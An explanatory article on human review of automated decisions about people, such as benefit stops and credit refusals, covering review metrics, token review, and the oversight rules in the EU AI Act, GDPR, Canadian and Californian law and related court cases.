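# Human review of automated decisions and its outsourcing to contractors

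## What is human review of an automated decision?

Human review of an automated decision is a person's check on what a computer system has concluded about someone, such as that a loan applicant is a bad risk, that a job candidate falls below the cut, or that a benefit payment should stop. The system may be a machine-learning model or a fixed set of rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, treats both as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A rule or design that has a person check the output, before or after it affects anyone, is a human-in-the-loop safeguard. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* gives a narrower definition, checkpoints where experts review, validate or override outputs "before they take effect", but one of its examples is a lender's review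 of a refusal that the applicant has already appealed. Common usage also includes reviews after a decision has taken effect. Many laws now require such a safeguard, and researchers have long doubted how well it works.

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from robotics, where a robot's sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back. A person placed in that circuit is literally in a loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that a decision about a person has no such return path, and argue that the metaphor hides what the human does. They would rather ask who takes part, at what stage of the process, what that person can see, when the person can step in, and whether stepping in changes anything.

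### One decision, from data to appeal

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a system to find claims it should no longer pay. The system checks each claimant's records (declared earnings, tax data, address) and over a year recommends stopping payments in 10,000 cases. In 500 of these the recommendation is wrong, perhaps because the tax data belong to someone else with the same name, and a person entitled to the money is about to lose it. The agency's rules require a person to approve each recommendation before payments stop.

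When the system uses a claimant's data to recommend stopping their payments, the recommendation joins a queue. A reviewer opens the file and either approves the stop or overrides it. An override is any decision that departs from the system's output. If the reviewer approves, the agency ends the payments and writes to the claimant. The claimant can appeal, and a different official or a tribunal then considers the case afresh.

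The claimant is the affected person. The agency is the deployer, which uses the system to decide about people and owes them the decision. The firm that supplied the software is the vendor. The reviewer is whoever checks the output, no matter who pays them. The agency may employ its own reviewers or hire a contractor, an outside firm that supplies them. The contractor may be the same company as the vendor. When a contractor reviews the output, the letter still has the agency's name on it, but the reviewer works for a firm the claimant has probably never heard of.

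The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs something close to this with its own staff. Its public record of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a model that uses live claim data to estimate the probability of fraud in requests for an advance on a first benefit payment. An employee looks at all the available information on each high-risk request and approves or declines it, and the claimant can appeal in the ordinary way. The employee does not see the score or learn that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in referrals from a control group as a precaution against bias. DWP writes that a human makes all payment decisions, but the same record mentions requests "approved automatically", so the human step seems to ensure only that no request is refused automatically.

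Review at the invented agency is also one-sided, because reviewers see only the 10,000 claims that the system picked out. They can correct a wrong decision to stop a claimant's payments, but they never see payments that the system wrongly allowed to continue.

Three rates describe what reviewers do with the queue. Suppose they override 400 of the 500 wrong recommendations and 190 of the 9,500 correct ones. The override rate, the share of all reviewed recommendations that they change, is 590 in 10,000, or 5.9%. The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that they correct, is 400 in 500, or 80%, so 100 people still lose money they are owed. The false-override rate, the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly change, is 190 in 9,500, or 2%.

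The override rate is the easiest of these measures to obtain and the least informative. Perfect reviewers would override exactly the 500 wrong stops, a rate of 5%. Reviewers who overrode 500 cases at random would have the same rate, but on average they would correct 25 errors and create 475 new ones. Someone who approved the whole queue unread would be right 95% of the time. To tell these reviewers apart, the agency has to know which recommendations were wrong. In ordinary work it doesn't know this, which is why it needs reviewers. It can, however, add seeded test cases, which contain known errors, to the queue and check whether anyone catches them.

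### When the person steps in

Under the agency's strict rule, no stop takes effect until someone has approved it. The agency could instead let the system stop payments while staff watched the output and stepped in when something looked wrong. Or it could leave everything to the system and have a person reconsider a case only when the claimant asks. European data protection law includes a right "to obtain human intervention", which Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* classes as human-in-the-loop automation even though the review comes after the decision. Reconsideration on request needs the fewest reviewers, but it relies on the people harmed by errors to find them. Of the 500 claimants whose payments stopped wrongly, a reviewer sees only the cases of those who understood the letter and wrote back, and they go without the money while they wait.

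Prior approval is usually called "in the loop" and monitoring "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and who therefore sees harm to individuals late. The prepositions are vague, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses a causal test to distinguish the first two roles. A person is in the loop, with a constitutive role, if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, with a corrective role, if the process produces a decision by default but they could prevent, modify or override it.

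Two systems can look almost identical on a screen but differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If a payment stops only once the reviewer clicks "approve", the review is a gate. If the payment stops after 48 hours unless the reviewer objects, the review is a switch. When the reviewer is off sick, the claimant keeps being paid under the first system but loses the payment under the second. A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate even if it has become routine, so the benefits agency's reviewers are in the loop.

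Baum and Laux also sort corrective roles by timing. Synchronous correction happens in time to change the current decision. Holding a week's stops for a batch check on Friday still qualifies, because the person checking can act before the stops take effect. Asynchronous correction means reviewing logs later and adjusting how the system treats future cases. Anticipatory correction means setting limits in advance and revising them with experience. For example, the agency might bar the system from recommending a stop for anyone in hospital. Reconsideration on request fits this scheme awkwardly because it comes after the stop has taken effect, like asynchronous correction, but reopens the individual decision, which asynchronous correction does not. It is probably best treated as a second decision process with its own gate.

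Under the causal test, someone who approves every case is part of the decision process, but approval alone does not make them an overseer. Baum and Laux define an overseer as a person who is systematically prepared for the job and in a position to monitor the process consciously and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also separates a task layer from an oversight layer, and it divides oversight into real-time correction of single outputs, systemic review of patterns across many outputs, and checks of compliance with law and contract. It is less strict than Baum and Laux about frontline work, since it counts a radiologist's correction of one AI-generated report as real-time oversight. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) applies the same division in practice. It lists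 general controls for any system that affects individuals and further controls for operators who have authority to suspend a system or disregard its decisions.

The benefits agency could therefore have someone approve all 10,000 stops without making anyone responsible for noticing that most of the wrong ones concern seasonal workers. The same person can hold both roles, but an approver then has to keep a critical distance from a process they help to run. Baum and Laux suggest two remedies: an independent overseer at a higher level, and software that shows the approver where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

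### How much the person can change

Gates can be narrow or wide. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the width using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source, the oracle, then receives an answer and continues. Here the program stands for the automated system and the oracle for the person. The width depends on how many real queries the program makes. A query is real if the program can branch on the answer and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs, so a query whose answer is ignored is not real. The person can also trigger an emergency stop, which halts the program with no output, but this power does not by itself make a query real.

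| Set-up | Real queries | At the benefits agency | Where it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only let the process run or halt it | The reviewer sees one recommendation and lets it through or blocks it | Fatigue, excessive trust in the machine, lack of courage to halt it |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the output | The system sets out the evidence and the reviewer chooses whether to stop, reduce, suspend or continue the payment | Unclear or incomplete information at the one point of choice; too little time |
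| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | The system asks about a gap in earnings, the reviewer phones the claimant, the system recalculates and asks again | Unclear roles, biases that build up over many steps, a busy exchange that changes little |

In terms of computability theory, trivial monitoring is a function computed without any input from the person. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the system consults the person, called the oracle, once and the answer is final. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the system can consult the person any number of times.

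The causal test and the formal account can classify the same reviewer in opposite ways. Baum and Laux treat a reviewer who can only approve or block as a gate, and so in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues treat the same reviewer as a trivial monitor, which they equate with being on the loop. The labels differ because the causal test depends on whether a decision could come out without the person, while the formal account depends on whether the person can affect the output. At the agency, the classification also depends on whether "payment continues" counts as an output. If it does, the reviewer chooses between two outputs and the set-up is an endpoint action. If it counts as the absence of an output, the reviewer has only halted the machine. This distinction doesn't matter to claimants, but they have good reason to care whether the reviewer can do something between approving and blocking, such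 as holding off for a month while payslips arrive.

The table's last column is based on a list of five places where a set-up can fail: the machine, the process and workflow, the interface, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws or workplace pressure. Chiodo and colleagues drew up the list from ethics consultations with start-ups and then compared it with the literature, so it works as a checklist but does not include failure rates. It helps people consider other causes before blaming someone. A reviewer who misses a case of mistaken identity may have been tired, but the tax match was already wrong, the screen may have hidden the date of birth, and the daily quota may have allowed only ninety seconds per file.

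Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction between the reviewer and the machine, because every real query reveals something about what the machine is doing. But a long exchange makes it hard to work out whose step led to a bad result. If the reviewer only makes a single choice at the end, their contribution is clear but the machine's reasoning remains hidden. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable. It should be less severe for a benefits system built on fixed rules, because an investigator can rerun the case with one answer changed and see what happens.

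### Token review and meaningful review

Even when many decisions go to a human reviewer, the reviewer may approve them all. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Token review, or rubber-stamping, is review in which a person approves outputs without real scrutiny or without the power to change them. The two often occur together, but automation bias is a tendency in the reviewer, while token review can result from working conditions alone. For example, even a sceptical reviewer who has only ninety seconds per file will produce token review.

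The EDPS considers a process effectively automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The regulator borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people make under a system's influence. Data protection law has a related category, the solely automated decision, which is one made without meaningful human involvement.

Meaningful review is review by someone with the authority, information, time and competence to reach a different result. Legal definitions vary, and some policies offer none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green found that seven of 41 policy documents call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines it precisely, though they mention competence, authority to override, and an understanding of how the algorithm works. The EDPS adds that reviewers need appropriate intentions,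 such as wanting the decisions to be fair. It also defines oversight as meaningful if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. This test is awkward because a well-equipped reviewer of a nearly faultless system would fail it, as there would be almost nothing to improve. Defining meaningful review by the reviewer's powers and working conditions lets us measure its effect on errors separately.

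### What review is for

People want human review to reduce errors, give the affected person a hearing, make someone answerable for the result, and give the decision public legitimacy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a human might play, which are condensed here to four. Some of the nine, such as preserving jobs and helping users operate the system, matter less when the decision is to stop someone's benefit.

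Correcting errors means more than fixing plain mistakes like the confused namesakes. A recommendation may follow the rules and still be wrong in context, as when the system treats a one-off payment of back wages as a regular salary. The system may also be accurate on its data but reproduce a bias in them. Which errors matter most depends on whose interests are considered. *AI under supervision* (Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, 2024) notes that a good credit decision for the applicant may be a poor one for the bank or for society. At the benefits agency, wrongly stopping a payment can leave a household unable to pay its rent, while wrongly overriding a stop costs the agency money.

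The case for a hearing is based on dignity. The strong form of the argument is that a decision by machine reduces a person to their data, and that a human's presence is itself a mark of respect. In the weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human has to do something for the affected person, such as consider their circumstances or let them contest the result. Answerability means that someone bears legal or moral responsibility. Legitimacy comes partly from reasons, which make a decision easier to accept, and partly from a person's mere presence, which signals that the authorities have done something about the risks of automation.

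A set-up can deliver any of these without the others because each requires different powers. Crootof and colleagues explain that a person there to correct errors must be able to change the result. A person there to justify the result must understand how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it, and a person there to take the blame needs neither.

Reviewers at the benefits agency might correct 450 of the 500 wrong stops from the files alone, without speaking to any claimants. A caseworker might phone every claimant and listen carefully, then find that the software accepts only the recommended outcome. A named officer might sign each stop with no time to read it, which would give the agency someone to blame. The researcher M. C. Elish calls the officer's position a moral crumple zone, because the officer absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact, protecting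 the system and the people who designed or bought it. Or the agency might simply announce that a person approves every stop, which might reassure the public whether or not the approvals are meaningful. Wilson and colleagues call such claims humanwashing, after greenwashing.

The purposes can also conflict. A legislator might keep a person in the process for the sake of dignity even if that means more errors, a trade-off that Crootof and colleagues consider debatable. They consider it "probably problematic" to accept more errors in order to have someone to blame. They want lawmakers to state which role they intend the person to play, because otherwise nobody can design the reviewer's job to fit that role or tell whether the reviewer is fulfilling it.

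## Which laws require a human to take part?

Laws that require human participation differ mainly in how involved the person must be. Some require only that someone be able to intervene. Others require a person to make the decision, or to become involved when the affected person complains. Data protection rules such as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead restrict decisions made without a human, so disputes under them are about how much human involvement is enough to avoid the restriction.

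### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties on human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, migration, biometric identification and access to essential services such as public benefits, and AI inside some regulated products. Article 14 covers how the vendor, which the Act calls the provider, designs the system, and Article 26 covers how the deployer uses it.

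Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the vendor must design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Vendors can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both, so they decide much of what the reviewer's job involves. At the benefits agency, for example, the software firm would decide whether the screen shows the date of birth behind a tax match.

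The vendor must also supply the system in a form that gives reviewers several abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies. At the agency, they would need to know that the tax match sometimes confuses people with the same name. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, including whether a score of 80 is a probability or only a rank. They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". For claimants, that presumably means payments continue, but Article 14 doesn't define the term.

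The fifth ability is to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. Laws rarely name a psychological tendency, and *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard this duty would be to enforce. A regulator can check that the screen shows a warning, but can't easily establish whether a reviewer was aware of the bias when deciding a case. The analysis also finds that the Act's focus on vendors doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the agency's vendor can warn reviewers about trusting the system too much, but the agency sets the quota that leaves them ninety seconds a file.

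Article 14 does not require anyone to use these abilities on every decision. The benefits agency could comply by having trained staff monitor a system that stopped payments unless they intervened. Baum and Laux would classify this arrangement as "on the loop".

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on CCTV with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and a false match can do some of its worst harm in those fields. Article 26 adds a weaker protection for searches of recorded footage by barring police from taking a decision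 with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because a reviewer's power to override decisions is of little use if a manager reverses every override. Support could be read to include enough time for each file, but the article sets no minimum, so a deployer that allows reviewers ninety seconds per file could argue that it had complied.

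Deployers must also follow the vendor's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and notify the vendor and the authorities. They must tell the people affected that the system is being used on them, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. It might be possible to calculate from those logs how often reviewers depart from the output, but Article 26 does not require anyone to do so.

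Neither article requires the deployer to employ the reviewer. Article 26 refers only to "natural persons" and leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A contractor's staff could therefore carry out the review, provided they are competent and the deployer gives them real authority over its decisions.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26. Both were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay was due to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.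 The European Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but the Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

If a system is already on the market on the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas explains that vendors can keep selling new units of the same model, as long as one unit was lawfully on the market in time and the design stays the same. An employer could therefore use a CV-ranking tool launched in November 2027 for years without owing its applicants any of the oversight described above. But vendors and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is.

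The Omnibus also softened the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which covers a deployer's staff and other people who operate AI on its behalf, including a contractor's reviewers. Deployers previously had to ensure that these people knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support their learning, but no particular level of knowledge is compulsory. The wording of the separate competence requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems is unchanged in the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

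### Decisions reserved for a person

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision when a federal department's system falls in the upper two of four impact levels. The department must assess each system's level before launch. Level I covers brief, reversible effects, and level IV covers irreversible, perpetual ones. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV the process must include specific points for human intervention. Training requirements also rise with the level, from none at level I to recurring courses at level IV, where the department must have a way to verify that employees have completed them.

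Whether a person has to take part depends on the level, which the department assesses itself. If the benefits agency were Canadian, it might reason that a wrongly stopped payment is a short-term problem because a successful appeal restores the money. That would suggest level II, where no person has to take part. But a claimant who lost their home before the appeal succeeded would find the effects much harder to reverse. The department has to publish its assessment, so outsiders can at least challenge the reasoning.

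The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers systems that assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. Canadian departments therefore have less to gain from adding a token reviewer than organisations whose obligations end once a person is involved.

The directive is also stricter than the AI Act about who makes the decision. It defines an administrative decision as one made by "an authorized official" of the institution under legal powers. This suggests that a contractor's employee could not make the final decision without such authority, though it does not specify how much preparatory work a contractor could do. The directive explicitly allows a contracted specialist to serve as one of the experts who review the system before launch.

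In November 2024 the Government of Canada circulated a draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), that dealt more directly with the quality of review. It would require departments to document human overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use them to find and correct problems. At the two higher levels, people would review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override them. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary in *Progress on AI in government* mentions better testing and monitoring and stronger accountability for senior officials, but not overrides.

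The EU's Platform Work Directive reserves a narrower set of decisions for humans. It protects people who find work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make a decision that does equivalent harm. Workers can ask the platform to review such a decision, and it must answer in writing within two weeks. *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (Baldini, 2025) lists the directive with the GDPR and the AI Act among the EU laws that mandate human oversight. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

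The directive also protects the reviewers. The people a platform puts in charge of oversight must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. A reviewer who reinstates many couriers may annoy their employer, so protection from dismissal makes the power to override more credible. The AI Act mentions this pressure only indirectly, through the word "authority". The directive's protection may help a contractor's employees less, because a platform that dislikes the contractor's overrides could decline to renew the contract without disciplining anybody.

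Several US states allow only clinicians to deny health insurance coverage on medical grounds. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified, licensed health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary. The clinician must consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law also covers insurers that use outside review companies, so the clinician doesn't have to be the insurer's employee. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

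Clinicians have professional duties and can lose their licences, which gives them a reason to resist a bad recommendation. An ordinary claims handler may have no such reason. But a licence is evidence of general competence, and it doesn't show that the clinician opened the file. These laws cover only refusals, as review at the benefits agency does. That limit makes sense if the laws are meant to protect patients from losing care.

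### Review when someone complains

The EU's Digital Services Act allows online platforms to remove a user's post or suspend their account entirely by machine. If the user complains through the platform's internal system, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Staff don't have to decide each complaint personally. One qualified employee might supervise a process that closes thousands of complaints a day, because the article sets no ratio of supervisors to complaints. The article also doesn't settle whether a contractor's moderators count as "staff", which matters because the industry outsources much of this work.

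US federal agencies must follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. A use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must train the people who operate these systems and arrange human oversight suited to the use. Where appropriate, they must also give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum does not require a person to make the first decision, so a claimant may have to wait for an appeal before anyone considers their case. It also does not specify who employs the reviewer, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the minimum practices in particular cases.

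### California's corroboration rule

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, regulates how employers discipline and dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). He approved SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it the first such law in the US.

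An employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the automated system. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the person. The employer doesn't need corroboration if the output was only one factor among several. The law does not define "solely" or "primarily", so employers have an incentive to describe the system's role as minor.

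The rules on evidence reduce that incentive. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary case, the employer must show that it either did not rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. An employer that does rely primarily on the output must also give the employee a written notice stating that a human reviewed and corroborated the output, with contact details for someone who can explain more. The employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which a large employer may consider minor, but courts can also award other remedies, including punitive damages.

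The law's most important weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate an output using the same data that produced it, instead of personnel files, a manager's evaluation, the employee's work or witness interviews. Suppose a warehouse system flags a packer as too slow from scanner logs. A manager who finds the same low numbers in those logs has arguably corroborated the flag, even if the real cause was a faulty scanner. *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), an earlier statement from McNerney's office, referred to "independent verification" in describing the Senate's version, but the enacted law does not require the verification to be independent.

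SB 947 also sets no standard of training, competence or seniority for the person who corroborates. The employer must "direct a human" to do it, and that wording does not exclude an employee of a contractor or of the vendor whose system produced the score.

### Powers, presence and proof

The table compares the laws by what they require of the person and what evidence they require of the organisation.

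| Law | Who takes part, and when | What the person can or must do | Can the reviewer be an outsider? | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general rule | Competent, trained people with authority, while the system is in use | Be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Yes, by implication | System logs; no measure of reviewers' accuracy |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | At least two such people, before anyone acts on a match | Separately verify and confirm the match | Yes, by implication | Confirmation by both people |
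| Canada's directive (2023 text) | An authorised official, before a decision at level III or IV | Make the final decision | Probably not for the final decision | Monitoring of outcomes; no measure of reviewers' accuracy |
| Platform Work Directive | A human, before suspension or termination; review on request | Make the decision; override automated ones | Not ruled out | An evaluation of the effects of decisions at least every two years |
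| California's SB 1120 | A licensed clinician, before a denial on medical grounds | Judge medical necessity from the patient's circumstances | Yes | No measure of errors caught |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff, after a complaint | Supervise the decision on the complaint | Unclear | Published counts of complaints and reversals |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained operators during use; a human reviewer on appeal, where appropriate | Oversee the system; reconsider the result | Not specified | Testing and monitoring of the AI system |
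| California's SB 947 | Any human the employer directs, where reliance is primary | Corroborate the output or prevent its use | Yes, by implication | Proof in a dispute that the employer followed the rules |

None of these laws requires an organisation to show what share of a system's errors its reviewers catch. The Platform Work Directive comes closest. Platforms must involve workers' representatives in their evaluations, and must change or stop using a system if they find that it discriminates or violates workers' rights. The reversal counts under the Digital Services Act resemble an override rate for contested decisions, but they leave out wrong decisions that users never contested and valid complaints that the platform rejected.

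Compliance is easier to check when a law covers reviewers' powers instead of their results. An inspector can quickly confirm that reviewers have an override button and have attended a course. It is harder to measure what share of errors they catch, partly because two competent doctors may disagree about whether a treatment was necessary.

An organisation could still meet most of these requirements while its reviewers corrected nothing. Suppose the benefits agency hires qualified people, trains them, warns them about automation bias and authorises them to override recommendations, and they then approve all 10,000, including the 500 wrong ones. A human would have made every final decision, as Canada's rule requires for high-impact decisions. For Article 26, the agency could point to the reviewers' training and authority. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the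 GDPR and AI Act* that neither EU law adequately addresses the quality of human oversight or the place of overseers in an organisation's governance.

The AI Act gives regulators some room to demand more. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. It includes no test of effectiveness, but a regulator could argue that oversight which never catches an error isn't effective. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and could use them to specify what evidence vendors and deployers should hold, such as results from test cases with planted errors.

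## When does a reviewer's part count in law?

Some laws restrict only the decisions that a machine makes alone or nearly alone. An organisation can avoid such a law by adding a reviewer, and it spends least when the reviewer does very little. At the benefits agency, spending ninety seconds on each of 10,000 files would take 250 hours, or about seven weeks' work for one person. If such a brief review counted as human involvement, the agency would no longer need a special legal ground for automating the stops. Claimants would keep their ordinary right of appeal but lose the extra rights that apply to automated decisions.

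Lawyers discuss this kind of escape openly. *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026), a post on the employment-law blog Law and the Workplace, advises employers to work out how they use automated tools and then consider changes that would keep those tools outside Colorado's new law. This is ordinary legal advice and need not harm anyone. An employer that wants to stay outside the law has to pay for thorough review if nothing less counts, but will probably pay only for a glance if that is enough.

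### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble lists refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects.

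An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The organisation must also give people meaningful information about the logic involved.

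Whether the article applies depends on the word "solely". In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected the literal reading, under which a single click by a clerk would be enough to stop the article applying. They warned organisations against fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it doesn't count.

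In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different way of avoiding the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the bank made the decisions. The bank could have replied that its own staff decided and that it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, which would have left OQ with nobody to ask.

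The court closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision whenever the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. In OQ's case, the German court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The bank's loan officer did not count as a human reviewer of SCHUFA's decision, because the officer acted after the score was produced and nobody at SCHUFA had exercised judgement about OQ. A firm that sells candidate scores to employers could be in the same position as SCHUFA.

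The court did not define "strongly". The natural evidence is how often the bank departs from the score, but its staff may rarely do so either because they are careless or because the scores are accurate. The judgment applies to the loan applicant in the same way in both cases. That seems defensible, since the applicant needs to know how the score came about in either case, but it means that good review doesn't necessarily take a score outside Article 22.

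In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of Uber's human reviewers. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The company said that specialists on a risk team in Kraków had investigated, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the human part was much more than symbolic, and that Uber had not heard the drivers before dismissing them. In the parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the Dutch courts treated automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as solely automated decisions.

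The two Uber rulings differ mainly in how much they required Uber's evidence to show. The lower court accepted the company's description of a review team, but on appeal Uber had to show what the team had actually contributed. Drivers could hardly have disproved the team's contribution, because they had never met the reviewers and didn't have the files. A deployer that uses a contractor faces an extra difficulty, because the contractor may own the records of who looked at what and for how long.

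In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting parts of Article 22. The proposal would turn the right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. These changes would make automated decisions easier to justify, and so reduce the incentive to add a token reviewer, but the word "solely" would remain. The proposal is in a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's duties.

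### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK has already gone further in that direction. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22. Article 22A covers significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts into statute a qualification that EU regulators had to add through guidelines. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count, which could tighten or loosen the test.

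Organisations may now make most solely automated decisions without a special ground. Article 22B still tightly restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. For other decisions, Article 22C requires safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A UK employer therefore gains less than a German one by pretending that a person decided, because it avoids these safeguards but could legally have automated the decision anyway.

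The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026. Like the statute, it equates "solely" with a lack of meaningful human involvement. It will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026. Until the ICO finalises it, the previous version remains available but does not reflect the new law.

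Employers' descriptions of their hiring tools are a poor guide to how they use them. The ICO gathered evidence from about 30 employers and found that many tools presented as "decision support" made decisions on their own. This sample is too small to show how common the problem is nationally. Employers have good reason to be careful when describing their practices to a regulator, so the mislabelling may often be an honest mistake. A recruitment manager who chooses from a shortlist may believe that a person made every decision, without thinking about the applicants the software had already removed.

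### California looks at the reviewer

California's privacy regulator won final approval for its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *California Gives Final Approval to New Regs* (2025). Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in fields such as hiring, housing and lending. "Substantially replace" means using the technology's output to decide without human involvement.

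*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out California's three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If all three conditions are met, the rules on automated decisions don't apply, even if the reviewer follows the output.

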